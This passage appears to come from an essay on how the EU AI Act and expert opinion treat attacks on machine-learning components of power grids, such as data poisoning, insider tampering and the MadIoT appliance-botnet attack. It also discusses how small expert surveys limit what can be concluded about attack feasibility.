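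Whether the Act's high-risk rules cover a grid model depends largely on the term "safety component". The recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A model that warns of dangerous instability might qualify. A load forecaster used for routine scheduling probably does not, because its purpose is to run the grid economically. The recitals also exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a learned detector of false data injection could fall outside the high-risk rules, even though attackers have a strong reason to fool it.

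For systems that qualify, the Act is more specific than the CIP standards. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. These match the terms in NIST's vocabulary almost one to one.

The Act's resilience requirement refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which fits an outsider. A vendor's engineer who edits the weights is neither unauthorised nor a third party in the ordinary sense. The duty to prevent data poisoning may still cover such edits, and a court might read "unauthorised third parties" broadly. But for this category the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside body, so the engineer's employer may be the only one to examine the model before sale.

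### Eighteen experts and a botnet of air conditioners

Regulators have to rely on somebody's judgement of which attacks are feasible, and the experts do not agree. In *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity* (2023), Singer, Pandey and colleagues surveyed 18 grid experts about well-studied threats. The experts disagreed about several of them, and Singer and colleagues suspect that inconsistent threat models are the cause. Sande-Ríos and colleagues cite this disagreement as the motivation for their adversary model.

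The disagreement was sharpest over an attack called MadIoT (manipulation of demand via the Internet of Things). The attacker takes over many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switches them on or off at the same time to upset the balance between supply and demand. MadIoT involves no machine learning, but it is a case where two competent groups reached opposite conclusions about the same attacker.

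Soltan, Mittal and Poor introduced the attack in *BlackIoT* (2018). Their simulations produced local outages and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick responded with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, which simulated a North American system of more than 5,000 buses, including the grid's protective equipment. The attack could still split the grid or force it to disconnect some customers in a controlled way, but in a wide range of cases the protections prevented a total blackout. Because both groups assumed the attacker had a botnet, much of their dispute was about how the grid would respond.

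Practitioners have good reasons to distrust academic attacks. They know about protections, operator habits and backup procedures that a standard test grid leaves out. They also know how hard it is to obtain a current network model or reach the right meters, a difficulty Liu and colleagues conceded in 2011. Sande-Ríos and colleagues read the survey as showing that threats able to cause real harm are rarer than the academic literature implies.

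Researchers can answer that practitioners have almost no experience of serious attacks, or at least of any that were noticed. Simple simulations can also underestimate attackers. Sande-Ríos and colleagues complain that many do not model the attacker's full capabilities and goals, and they take past blackouts as a sign that the industry may be unprepared for highly capable attackers.

Part of the disagreement may disappear once each side states its assumptions. In the earlier example with nine sensor sites, a researcher who assumed the attacker already had access could call the attack 82% successful, while an operator who included the chance of gaining access could put its chance of success at 4%, and both would be right. The remaining dispute would be about the chance of gaining access, which the operator is better placed to estimate.

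A survey of 18 people is too small to settle such a number. To illustrate with invented figures, if nine of 18 randomly chosen experts called an attack feasible, the 95% confidence interval for all experts would run from about 26% to 74%. Comparisons between groups are even less certain. If academics and practitioners held the same views, a gap at least as large as six of nine academics against three of nine practitioners saying yes would still arise by chance about a third of the time. The survey is good evidence that informed people disagree, but it tells us little about which group is right or how far apart they are.

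The survey was also about threats to the grid in general. No published survey appears to cover which attackers grid experts expect to target a machine-learning component, or whether they worry more about a vendor's engineer than about an intruder.

A utility could put those questions to its own staff, and would get more useful answers by asking each group about what it knows. Control-centre staff can judge whether an operator would spot a false label by glancing at the frequency display. Procurement staff know which vendors keep copies of the training archive, and network engineers know who can reach the phasor data concentrator. If each group were asked only whether an attack on the classifier is "realistic", it would have to guess at the parts the others know.
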